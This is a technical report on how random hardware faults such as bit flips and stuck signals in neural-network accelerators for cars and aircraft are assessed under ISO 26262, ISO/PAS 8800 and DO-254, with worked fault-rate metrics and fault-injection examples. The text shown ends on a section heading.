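# Hardware faults in neural networks for cars and aircraft: ISO 26262, DO-254 and the evidence they require

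## Hardware faults, neural networks and the two standards

Neural networks in cars and aircraft perform tasks such as finding pedestrians in a camera image or a runway in the view ahead. The chips they run on can fail physically, for example when a particle flips a stored bit, a connection wears through or a transistor sticks in one state. Engineers have long had rules for showing that such faults stay rare or harmless. For road vehicles, the main rules are in ISO 26262, an international standard on the safety of electrical and electronic systems. For airborne electronics, they are in DO-254, a guidance document that the aviation authorities of the United States and Europe recognise. Both were developed around designs in which an engineer had specified every part. A neural network learns most of its behaviour from examples, and it is much less clear what would count as evidence that a hardware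 fault in it does no harm.

### What the chip computes and where it keeps the numbers

A network consists of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers, called activations, into another list, which feeds the next layer. The last list holds the answer, for instance a score for "pedestrian" at each place in an image. A layer's weights determine how it transforms its input. They are numbers that a training program has adjusted in small steps until the network's answers matched a large set of labelled examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Inference means running the trained network on new data.

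Inference is mostly multiplication and addition. For one output value y of a layer, the chip computes

y = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where the a's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is a learned constant, the bias. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.1, the output is 0.1 + 1 − 0.75 = 0.35. A simple non-linear function follows, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In the convolutional layers common in image processing, the chip slides one small set of weights across the whole image, so a single weight takes part in the output at every position.

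An accelerator is a processor, or part of a chip, built for this arithmetic. Li, Hari and colleagues describe the general layout in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. Ordinary memory chips (DRAM) hold most of the data, a global buffer on the accelerator holds copies of the data needed next, and an array of processing elements does the calculations, each with a multiplier, an adder and some storage. In Eyeriss, the research accelerator on which they based their model, every processing element has separate small stores for weights, inputs and partial sums. Latches, circuits that hold one bit each, carry values from one step of the calculation to the next.

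*Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler design, a grid of cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock cycle. Each cell keeps one 8-bit weight in a register while the activations stream past it. A 32-bit accumulator at the end of each line of cells collects the total. The chip then right-shifts the total to scale it back to 8 bits and applies ReLU.

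Besides weights and intermediate values, an accelerator holds control state: which layer is running, how large it is, where the next weights are in memory, and how many bits to shift the totals right. One flipped bit in this state can corrupt every output of a layer. For example, if the shift is 7 (binary 0111), a flipped bit can change it to 3 (0011). Every output of the layer is then sixteen times too large, up to the limit of what 8 bits can hold, until the chip reloads the setting.

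How far a data error spreads also depends on where it occurs. A wrong bit in an accumulator corrupts one output value. In a weight register, it corrupts every sum that uses the weight until the next weight loads, and in DRAM it can corrupt every inference until software rewrites the memory. *AFarePart* (2025), a study of how to divide a network among several accelerators, therefore separates weight faults from activation faults.

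### Transient and permanent faults

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. A flipped bit is a fault, the wrong sum it produces is an error, and a pedestrian missed as a result is a failure, though many faults never lead to failure.

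A transient fault occurs once and disappears. The best-known kind is the single-event upset, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit without damaging the circuit. Chip engineers also call these soft errors. The wrong value stays until something overwrites it. Electromagnetic interference, dips in the supply voltage and timing problems can have the same result. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of image-generating networks, explains that a lower supply voltage slows the circuit while a faster clock leaves it less time, and that past some point the chip stores a result before the calculation has finished.

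Permanent faults are lasting defects caused by ageing, fabrication flaws and electromigration, the gradual displacement of metal in a wire by the current flowing through it. If a wire in a multiplier sticks at 1, the product is wrong whenever that wire should carry a 0 and right otherwise. ISO also recognises intermittent faults, which come and go, typically in a component that is about to fail.

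Engineers usually analyse hardware faults with a fault model, an assumption about what a physical fault does to bits or signals, rather than by modelling the physics. *Similar but Different* (2023), from Verification Academy, a training site run by Siemens, recommends modelling transient faults as flipped bits and permanent faults as signals stuck at 0 or 1. ISO 26262 allows this simplification.

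Fault rates are measured in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues take 10 FIT as the limit for soft errors in an entire chip at the strictest automotive level. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, 10 FIT comes to about three failures a year. A FIT figure depends on which faults are included. A part's raw fault rate covers every fault, including those that don't change the output and those that a protective circuit catches.

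### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

The harm a bit flip does depends on which bit it hits and on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its magnitude is the fraction part, a number from 1 up to 2, times 2^(stored exponent − 127). For 0.5, the fraction part is 1 and the stored exponent is 126, which gives 1 × 2⁻¹.

Many accelerators use 8-bit integers instead. The chip stores a whole number from −128 to 127, and multiplying it by a scale factor gives the value it represents. With a scale factor of 1/128, the chip stores 0.5 as 64. Jonckers and colleagues restricted their scale factors to powers of two so that the hardware could shift bits instead of dividing.

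| Format | Bit flipped | Stored bits | Value of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | none | 0 01111110 000…000 | 0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 000…001 | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | top exponent bit | 0 11111110 000…000 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | none | 01000000 | 0.5 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | lowest bit | 01000001 | 0.5078 |
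| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | top bit | 11000000 | −0.5 |

In the small sum above, where the correct output was 0.35, flipping the lowest fraction bit of the weight 0.5 changes the seventh decimal place. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 2 × 0.5 into 2 × 2¹²⁷, which is just past the largest number the format can hold, so the result is infinity. The effect also depends on the direction of the flip. The second exponent bit of 0.5 is a 1, and when it flips to 0 the weight shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so the sum effectively loses one term.

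With 8-bit weights, a single flip can do only limited damage. The worst case turns 0.35 into −1.65, which the ReLU then sets to zero. Large errors are still possible in 8-bit accelerators because their accumulators are 32 bits wide. If the total is positive, a flip from 0 to 1 in the second-highest bit adds more than a billion to it, and scaling back to 8 bits then gives the largest available value, 127. If the total is negative, the same bit flips from 1 to 0 and makes the total more negative, so the ReLU returns zero, as it would have done without the fault.

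That disappearance is called masking. Rounding also masks faults, because the right shift discards the lowest bits of the total along with most errors in them. An error that reaches the output without raising an alarm is a silent data corruption. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that labels a truck as a bird after a soft error, so the car might hit the truck.

### Three causes of a missed pedestrian

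An automatic braking system might miss a person in plain view for at least three reasons, which the driver could not tell apart. A particle may have flipped a bit in the memory that stores the network's weights. The compiler, which translates the trained network into instructions for the accelerator, may have mishandled a layer. Or everything may have worked as built, but the network never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs because its training images contained hardly any.

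The flipped bit is a random hardware fault, a physical fault that arises at an unpredictable time in a working part. The resulting failures follow a probability distribution, and Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for safety-analysis software, adds that engineers can predict their rates with reasonable accuracy. The compiler error is a systematic fault, a mistake in specification, design or manufacture that is present in every copy. A failure rate means little for such a fault, which engineers remove by changing the design or the process. The gap in the training data is a functional insufficiency, meaning that the network gives a wrong output on working hardware because of what it did or did not learn.

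The distinction matters for a common protective measure, which is to run the same network on two identical chips and compare the outputs. A bit flip in one chip makes the outputs differ, and the system can react. The compiler error and the training gap produce the same wrong output on both chips, so the comparison does not detect them. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes this point about systematic failures in general, stating that simple redundancy cannot prevent them, because both copies fail in the same way.

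Replaying the recorded image helps to tell the causes apart. The training gap shows up wherever the network runs, including on the developers' computers. The compiler error shows up in every car with that software, but disappears when the developers run the original, uncompiled network. A permanent fault recurs in one car only. A bit flip is transient and usually leaves no trace once the car has restarted and reloaded its memory, so accident investigators who find no trace of a fault can't rule one out.

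The cause of a fault cannot be determined from its duration alone. If designers choose a supply voltage that is too low for the clock speed, the resulting errors may come and go like those from particle strikes, but the fault is systematic. ISO notes that timing irregularities of this sort can lead to intermittent faults. Causes can also combine. If a gap in the training data leaves a network barely able to recognise a person in a wheelchair, a small hardware error may be enough to make it miss them.

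For cars, which document applies depends on the cause. ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024), the specification for artificial intelligence, covers all three causes, which it calls output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It adapts or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and builds on ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022) for functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 covers the risk from systems that are inadequately specified or do not perform well enough.

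### ISO 26262

ISO 26262, issued by the road vehicles committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, for road vehicles. The first edition, published in 2011, covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and the second, published in 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles. The standard addresses hazards from systematic and random malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, from development to decommissioning. Developers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the event could occur (exposure), and by how well the people involved could still avert harm (controllability). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. A malfunction gets a D if it could kill someone in an everyday driving situation and the driver could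 do little about it. The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply to the parts concerned, including numerical targets for random hardware faults. The draft of the next edition's hardware volume went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, and the 2018 edition stands until the new one is adopted.

### DO-254

RTCA, an American body that writes technical guidance for aviation, published DO-254 in April 2000, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-80. DO-254 gives guidance on design assurance, which means planning, specifying, designing and verifying airborne electronics in a way that prevents or catches mistakes. In the United States, the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) recognises it as one acceptable way of meeting the airworthiness rules, and EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic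 Hardware (AEH)* (2020) does the same in Europe. The Development (or Design) Assurance Level, DAL, indicates how much rigour is required of the developer, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At levels A and B, the FAA expects requirements to be validated independently, while at level C only a limited set of the FAA's objectives applies. Upsets caused by single particles are more frequent at altitude, but the FAA's circular does not address the effects of such particles on the hardware, which are covered in separate aviation documents.

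### A weight has no requirement of its own

Both standards depend on engineers being able to say what each part of a design is for. ISO defines an architecture as a description of a system's building blocks, their boundaries and interfaces, and the requirements on each block. The FAA calls a correct and complete set of requirements "the cornerstone of the development assurance process", and at levels A and B it expects a review that traces the detailed design back to those requirements.

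The accelerator itself fits this scheme well enough. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers has an obvious specification, and a test bench can try all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The network's weights do not fit, although they resemble what ISO 26262 calls calibration data, parameter values that developers set after building the software. One of ISO's examples is the value for an engine's low idle speed. An engineer can explain what the idle speed does, what range it may take and what would happen if it doubled, but nobody can do this for a weight of 0.5 in the fortieth layer of a network. Training set that value together with millions of others, and a second training run from a different starting point would produce other weights that do the job about as well. If the weight changed to 0.5078, engineers would have no specification to check it against and could only run the whole network on many images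 to see whether its answers got worse.

This changes how a safety engineer can judge a fault. In a conventional brake controller, the engineer traces a stuck signal through the design to work out whether it could prevent braking. In a neural network, the effect of a stuck signal passes through a very large number of sums, where most errors shrink or vanish and a few grow. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports that how faults propagate at the hardware level is often not well understood.

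The one requirement that a developer can write for any weight is that the memory must return the stored value. Error-correcting codes can meet this requirement, and duplicated processors can check the arithmetic, without regard to what the weight is for. If a developer protects everything this way, it hardly matters to the hardware argument that the component was learned. However, full duplication uses more chip area and energy, and Li and colleagues consider it too expensive for these systems. Most developers will therefore want to protect only part of the chip and rely on the network to tolerate the remaining faults. They then have to show which faults it tolerates, how often and on which images, and the design documents do not contain this information.

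## What ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of automotive hardware

ISO 26262 has twelve parts, and its rules for chips are mainly in Part 5, which covers hardware development from safety requirements through design to testing (ISO, 2018). Developers have to calculate what share of random hardware faults their design controls and how often the rest would violate a safety goal. A safety goal is a top-level requirement on the vehicle, such as that it must brake for a pedestrian in its path. Part 5 applies to both fixed and programmable chips, including neural-network accelerators of either kind. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, mostly refers developers back to ISO 26262 for hardware faults.

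### Safe, single-point, residual and latent faults

Under Part 5, engineers classify random hardware faults by how they could affect a safety goal. A safe fault, such as a stuck bit in a test circuit that the car never uses on the road, would not noticeably raise the chance of violating the goal. Safety mechanisms, such as error-correcting codes, detect or control faults. A fault that could violate the goal on its own is a single-point fault if no safety mechanism covers that piece of hardware, and a residual fault if a mechanism covers the hardware but misses that particular fault.

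Some faults do harm only in combination with a second fault. For example, if the circuit that checks a memory for errors stops working, the network's answers stay correct, but the next flipped bit will go undetected. If the system reports the broken circuit or the driver notices a symptom, someone can act before the second fault occurs. If neither happens, the first fault is called latent.

A safety mechanism must also act within the fault tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the earliest moment it could lead to a hazard. ISO does not count slower mechanisms in the metrics. A self-test that runs when the car starts therefore doesn't protect against a fault that occurs ten minutes later and makes the network miss a pedestrian. It can still find latent faults, for which, at ASIL C and D, Part 5 suggests a detection interval no longer than one drive, from power-up to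 power-down.

Part 5 of ISO 26262 requires mechanisms against transient faults only where those faults are relevant, for instance because of the chip technology. They are usually relevant for an accelerator with megabytes of on-chip memory.

### The three metrics and their targets

The single-point fault metric (SPFM) is the share of the total fault rate that is neither single-point nor residual. With λ for a fault rate, summed over all the safety-related hardware,

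SPFM = 1 − (λ_single-point + λ_residual) / λ_total

The latent fault metric (LFM) leaves those two classes out and asks what share of the remaining rate is free of latent faults:

LFM = 1 − λ_latent / (λ_total − λ_single-point − λ_residual)

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the average rate per hour, over the vehicle's operating life, at which random hardware faults violate the safety goal. The two metrics above are percentages, so they don't measure this rate. PMHF includes single-point and residual faults in full, as well as pairs of faults, which usually add little. If a checking circuit fails undetected at a rate of 100 FIT, and the faults it should catch occur at 1,000 FIT, then over a life of 10,000 hours the pair contributes about ½ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.5 FIT. The calculation assumes that a part's failure rate is constant over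 its life, which is no longer true once a chip's wiring is wearing out. *SISSA* (2024), a study of fault monitoring in vehicle networks, traces this assumption to ISO 26262.

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

These targets are recommendations at ASIL B, and there are none at ASIL A. Even at C and D, a developer who misses a requirement can justify the miss with a rationale, which must then be evaluated under Part 2 of the standard. As an alternative to the PMHF, engineers can use the evaluation of each cause of safety goal violation (EEC), in which they examine each identified hardware fault individually instead of adding up the faults' contributions.

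### A chip with a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT

Take an accelerator with a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT, and assume at first that every fault in it could violate an ASIL D safety goal. Its safety mechanisms have a diagnostic coverage of 99%, meaning that they detect or control 99% of the fault rate. The figures might break down like this:

| Part of the chip | Raw fault rate | Coverage | Rate left over |
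|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights and activations | 800 FIT | 99.5% | 4 FIT |
| Multipliers and accumulators | 150 FIT | 98% | 3 FIT |
| Control registers | 50 FIT | 94% | 3 FIT |
| Whole chip | 1,000 FIT | 99% | 10 FIT |

The SPFM is 1 − 10/1,000 = 99%, which just meets the target for ASIL D. The LFM depends on how much of the other 990 FIT is latent. If 100 FIT come from stuck memory cells that the error-correcting code repairs at every read without reporting them, those faults are latent, because the code could not correct a second bad bit in the same word. The LFM is then 1 − 100/990 = 89.9%, slightly below the target, and the designers would have to make the memory report its corrections.

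The PMHF target is harder to meet. The 10 FIT left over use up the whole allowance, which must also cover everything else that serves the safety goal, including the camera, the power supply, the brake controller and the wiring between them. Li and colleagues therefore set a lenient limit when they allowed a whole chip 10 FIT for soft errors. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a ready-made control unit with a PMHF of 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for the remaining hardware. If the accelerator were also allowed 3 FIT, its coverage would have to rise from 99% to 99.7%.

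Alternatively, the developers could challenge the assumption that every fault is dangerous. Suppose they show that 90% of the chip's faults never affect the network's answers in a way that matters. Only 100 FIT can then violate the safety goal, and mechanisms that catch 90% of those leave the same 10 FIT. In this calculation, the network's tolerance replaces most of the protection. Evidence about masking is therefore very valuable to a chip designer, but an error in it is dangerous. If only 80% of the faults are actually harmless, the chip has 20 FIT left over instead of 10.

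### Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis

The table above is a very small failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), the spreadsheet that yields the metrics. Engineers divide the hardware into parts and subparts, give each a raw fault rate, and list the ways it can fail. For each failure mode they estimate what share of the faults could violate the safety goal and how much of that share the safety mechanisms catch. In the simplest case,

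rate left over = raw rate × share that can violate the goal × (1 − coverage)

and the sum over all rows gives the numbers for the SPFM.

Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, show how much the SPFM depends on the estimates used to calculate it. They analysed a small buffer memory with an error-correcting code. The circuit that decodes the stored words had no protection of its own, so they first assumed, cautiously, that all 986 possible faults in its active part were dangerous and undetected. This gave an SPFM of 85.35%. An automated analysis of the circuit then found that only 49.6% of those faults could violate the safety goal, and that existing checks caught 37.4% of the dangerous ones. It also lowered the estimated coverage for the encoding circuit from 99.9% to 97%. With the new estimates, the SPFM rose to 90.60%, enough for ASIL B, without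 any change to the hardware.

In the same study, a larger version of the memory, with 1,024 entries instead of 16, reached an SPFM of 97.17%, enough for ASIL C. The number of faults in the unprotected control logic rose from 658 to 17,466, but the percentage improved because the well-protected memory grew even more. An accelerator also consists largely of memory, so it can reach a high SPFM with a poorly protected controller. Only the PMHF, which is an absolute rate, would reveal the problem.

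Such an analysis would be much less conclusive for an accelerator, because a fault in almost any multiplier can change the network's scores, but not every change makes the car miss a pedestrian.

### What Part 11 adds for semiconductors

The second edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) added Part 11, which covers semiconductors. Part 11 is guidance only, and other interpretations of the requirements are possible. Much of it is about how to fill in a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) for a chip.

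Coverage claims must match the fault models they are based on. Suppose stuck signals cause 80% of the cases of a failure mode and short circuits cause the other 20%. A test that catches 95% of the stuck signals but no short circuits then has a coverage of 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, not 95%. If the distribution of the fault rate among the failure modes is unknown, engineers may divide it evenly or use expert judgement with supporting arguments, and they should check how much the result depends on that choice.

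The level of detail the analysis needs depends on how the hardware is protected. If two processor cores run in lockstep and compare results, the analysis can treat the processor as a single unit, because the comparison catches a wrong result whatever caused it. A software self-test finds only some faults, so the failure modes need a finer breakdown. Likewise, the inner workings of an accelerator need little analysis if it is fully duplicated, but more if it is only partially protected.

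Most chip makers do not know which vehicle their product will go into. ISO 26262 lets them develop it as a "safety element out of context", working from assumptions about its use that the buyer must later check. In one example from Part 11, the maker of a memory assumes that software will respond to each corrected error, but the buyer leaves that software out for performance reasons. Accelerator makers usually don't know which network their chip will run either, so they cannot say which faults the network will mask.

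Under Part 11, engineers adapting a chip's analysis to the complete system may take into account other safety mechanisms and "failure masking" in that system, if they can justify it. A developer could therefore start from the chip maker's cautious figures and claim a reduction for faults the network tolerates. ISO does not describe what justification would be sufficient for a learned function. Part 11's chapters on particular technologies cover digital components and memories, analogue circuits, programmable logic, multi-core chips and sensors, and none has a heading for AI accelerators.

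### Fault injection in ISO 26262

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults into a system, or a model of it, to observe the effect. ISO 26262 recommends it mainly for testing safety mechanisms. Part 5 lists it among the methods for checking that the safety mechanisms in the integrated hardware are complete and correct, and grades it "highly recommended" at ASIL C and D. Even at that grade, developers may use another method if they explain why it serves the purpose.

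Part 4, on system development, has further lists of test methods. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, drew on two of them to plan the assessment of a battery monitor. One list contains methods for showing that the system implements its safety requirements correctly. The other contains methods for testing how well safety mechanisms work, including how quickly they act and which failure modes they cover. The researchers chose fault injection to test, for example, whether a comparison between redundant sensors would detect a sensor stuck at a plausible value.

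At chip level, fault injection also supplies numbers for the FMEDA. Part 11 has a general section on fault injection and another on simulating faults in digital components. According to *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability and Automation For Validation And Metric Closure*, by Cha, Garg and colleagues, the guidance lets engineers classify faults by combining simulation, emulation (running the design on special hardware) and formal analysis (proving properties of a circuit without running test inputs). The paper's own campaign shows how raw counts become the final metric. The chip was an automotive processor with a neural processing unit, but the campaign covered its "safety island", a separate block with its own processor.

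Cha and colleagues drew a random sample of 4,782 from the 636,046 possible stuck-at faults in that processor and its cache. The safety mechanisms detected 3,125 of them, or 65%. Another 79 changed an output without raising an alarm, 616 had no visible effect, 234 were in unused logic, and the emulator could not inject the other 728. The team then used formal tools and engineering judgement to classify the undetected faults. They excluded 733, either because they could not inject them or for other reasons, classed 575 as safe, and counted the remaining 349 as residual. The mechanisms therefore detected 90% of the faults that were neither excluded nor classed as safe (3,125 of 3,474).

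Most of the increase from 65% to 90% came from deciding which of the faults missed by the mechanisms were safe. In an ordinary processor, an engineer can often defend such a decision by pointing to a disabled timer or an unused configuration. In an accelerator, the claim that a fault is safe may rest only on the network's outputs for a set of test images.

Measured coverage also depends on the test inputs. In the safety island's bus logic, tests detected 3.27% of the faults with the first set of inputs, and better inputs raised this to 5.50% and then 9.80%. A low figure can therefore mean that the tests never exercised the faulty circuit. *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019) notes that injecting faults gives precise coverage figures but takes a great deal of computation, while sampling saves computation but reduces confidence.

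The term "fault injection" can mislead. Skoglund and colleagues describe it in terms of flipped bits and stuck signals, but their experiment fed disturbed sensor readings to a network that estimates a battery's charge. That tests how the network copes with bad input on healthy hardware. It gives an assessor no direct evidence about the effect of a flipped bit in the network's weights, even if the test report has "fault injection" in its title.

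### ISO/PAS 8800:2024

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, on 13 December 2024 as a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full standard. The scope includes random hardware errors of AI elements, such as a trained model. ISO states that the document concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

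ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers hardware in much less depth than its scope might suggest. None of its chapter headings concerns hardware faults, and its introduction describes the safety analysis as "focused on insufficiencies". According to the introduction to the August 2024 draft, the document dealt with malfunctions of an AI system by tailoring or extending clauses from Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, which cover system development, software development and supporting processes. The list did not include Part 5, which covers hardware development. An annex to the draft with a "gap analysis" for machine learning had sections on Parts 4 and 6 only.

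The published introduction no longer names any parts of the ISO 26262 series and refers instead to its "relevant clauses", which could include Part 5. But the annex has the same title and takes up seven pages in both versions, so ISO is unlikely to have added an analysis of Part 5 in the four months between them.

ISO/PAS 8800 contains one explicit requirement on hardware faults. To argue that random hardware faults and classic systematic faults pose no unreasonable risk, developers must fulfil the requirements of the ISO 26262 series. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists this among the requirements for the AI system. The example concerns a network that finds stop signs in camera images, and it covers only functional insufficiencies. It assumes that others handle errors from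 random hardware failures and from systematic faults in the platform that runs the network.

### Part 5 unchanged, or a gap

On one reading, Part 5 applies to an accelerator exactly as it does to any other chip, and PAS 8800 doesn't need to add anything. The requirement that Hawkins lists supports this reading. So does the division that Skoglund and colleagues take from PAS 8800, in which the new specification covers the AI system and the trained model, while everything that is not AI stays under ISO 26262. A multiplier is not AI, even when it does a neural network's calculations, so it would stay under ISO 26262. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) similarly argues that if a neuron in a running network randomly changes its connection, the fault only looks specific to machine learning and is really a conventional fault in the underlying software. The same argument applies to the memory and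 circuits that the software runs on.

On this reading, the gap analysis leaves out Part 5 because ISO found no gap there. Parts 4 and 6 need adapting because machine learning changes how developers specify, build and test software. Particles still strike memory cells at the same rate, and error-correcting codes still repair the same share of flipped bits.

The other reading, which starts from the definition of the fault classes, is that a gap remains. Part 5 requires engineers to decide whether a fault can violate a safety goal, but neither document provides a way to decide this for a learned function. In Hawkins's stop sign example, the network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. At 50 km/h a car covers that distance in just under six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 170 pictures in that time. A particle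 that corrupts one intermediate value spoils at most one of them, which the requirement easily tolerates. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every frame until the memory reloads. If it stops the network from detecting stop signs, it is clearly dangerous. But it may only lower the detection rate from 96% to 94%, in which case the network fails its requirement even though the car would probably still stop at almost every sign.

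An engineer could class a fault as dangerous if it pushes the detection rate below 95%. This would require measuring the detection rate with each fault present, on enough images to tell 94% from 96%. The classification would also depend on how far above 95% the fault-free network scores. A network that scores 99% could tolerate many more faults than one that scores 95.1%, and the number of faults classed as safe would change with every retraining. The software-supported method for building safety cases in *ACCESS* (2024) recalculates the SPFM whenever the FMEDA changes, but the measurements behind the FMEDA would still have to be repeated for each new network.

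This problem also involves both AI and non-AI elements. Under the definition Skoglund and colleagues use, the weights belong to the trained model, which falls under PAS 8800, while the memory that holds them falls under ISO 26262. A flipped weight is therefore a memory fault whose effect appears in the model. The memory team knows the fault rate, and the network team can find out what a changed weight does. Unless someone assigns the task of connecting the two, each team can assume that the other has covered it, an assumption that is explicit in the BSI example.

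Deciding how much risk to allow for each cause is also difficult. Hawkins describes an analysis that sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. If that number were one, the rate at an average of 30 miles per hour would be about 30 million FIT, compared with the 10 FIT that Part 5 allows for random hardware failures at ASIL D. The two figures are not directly comparable, since other parts of the car may compensate for a missed sign, but someone still has to derive both from one acceptable level of risk for the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that this has already been done. According to the paper, it has not been done for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

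*On the Application of ISO 26262* observed in 2018 that many of the standard's detailed analysis techniques become very burdensome or even impossible for automated vehicles, because these vehicles need hardware several orders of magnitude more powerful than that of traditional control systems. The problem affects all large processors, but it is extreme for an accelerator whose faults must all be tested against thousands of images.

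The first reading is correct about the obligation. PAS 8800 refers developers to ISO 26262 for random hardware faults, and nothing in it exempts an accelerator from Part 5. The gap is in the method, because the two documents require a developer who wants credit for faults that the network masks to justify it, but don't describe how. This doesn't affect a developer who counts every fault as dangerous and protects the chip accordingly.

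### ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO 21448, which often appears alongside these standards, addresses functional insufficiencies and is meant for systems that rely on sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings. ISO notes that it would therefore not apply to an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, whereas PAS 8800 would. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026).

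ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report for all industries. It lists hardware issues among the risk factors of AI systems but gives guidance without prescribing one approach. It also sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety standards can handle them. PAS 8800 adopts much of this general framework and states that ISO 26262 is sufficient for Class I, the simplest class.

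### The next editions

The third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. In January 2024, the safety-testing company UL wrote in *what to expect with version 3 of iso 26262* (2024) that it did not expect the release until some time in 2027. For machine learning, UL announced that Part 6, on software, would be tailored and an annex on configuration extended. The ballot on the draft of Part 5 runs until early January 2027. ISO is balloting Part 8 in parallel, which includes the evaluation of hardware elements and the use of service history as evidence. The scope in the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* is unchanged from 2018 and does not mention AI. Guidance on accelerators would fit better in Part 11, which ISO has been revising since October 2024.

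PAS 8800 is also due for replacement, as ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publication. One proposed standard, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2: General requirements*, had the same scope, including random hardware errors. ISO listed the proposal as abandoned (stage code 00.98) on 16 March 2026. The 2024 specification remains available.

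## What DO-254 and aviation safety assessment ask of airborne hardware

Aviation has no single document equivalent to Part 5 of ISO 26262. DO-254 is meant to keep design mistakes out of airborne hardware. Engineers address random failures in the system safety assessment, where they estimate how often a system will fail dangerously and compare that rate with a limit that depends on how bad the failure would be. They usually follow ARP4761A, guidelines from the standards body SAE International. A flipped bit in a network's weight memory is therefore mainly a matter for the safety assessment, although DO-254 governs the design of the circuits that should correct it.

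### Limits on random failures

The assessment starts from the aircraft's functions. Engineers list the ways in which each function can fail, called failure conditions, and rate their severity. For a system that finds the runway in a camera image, one failure condition might be that it shows no runway. A worse one would be that it shows the runway in the wrong place without a warning. The severity determines the DAL and also a limit on the average probability per flight hour. For large aeroplanes, the guidance on the airworthiness rules gives these limits for each failure condition:

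| Severity | Usual DAL | Limit per flight hour | The same in FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 |

The figure for minor failure conditions is only a reference value, and developers need not calculate whether they meet it. Under the rules, there is also a separate requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A design in which one stuck memory cell could bring down the aircraft would be unacceptable even if the rate of that fault were 0.001 FIT.

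To find out whether a design meets the limits, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that lead to each failure condition. They add the rates of two failures if either is enough to cause the condition, and multiply the probabilities if both must occur. For example, if the network misplaces the runway once in 10,000 hours and an independent check misses one in 1,000 of these errors, the pilots see a misplaced runway about once in 10 million hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure condition. The multiplication is valid only if the network and the check fail independently, so engineers also look for common causes that could make both fail.

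The DAL does not enter this calculation, because a neutron is just as likely to hit a chip developed to DAL A as one developed to DAL D. *Single Event Effect Mitigation Techniques Report* (Mutuel, 2016), a study by the avionics company Thales for the FAA, explains that DALs address systematic errors in hardware and software, whereas particle strikes are random events and belong in the fault tree.

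### A flipped weight in the two processes

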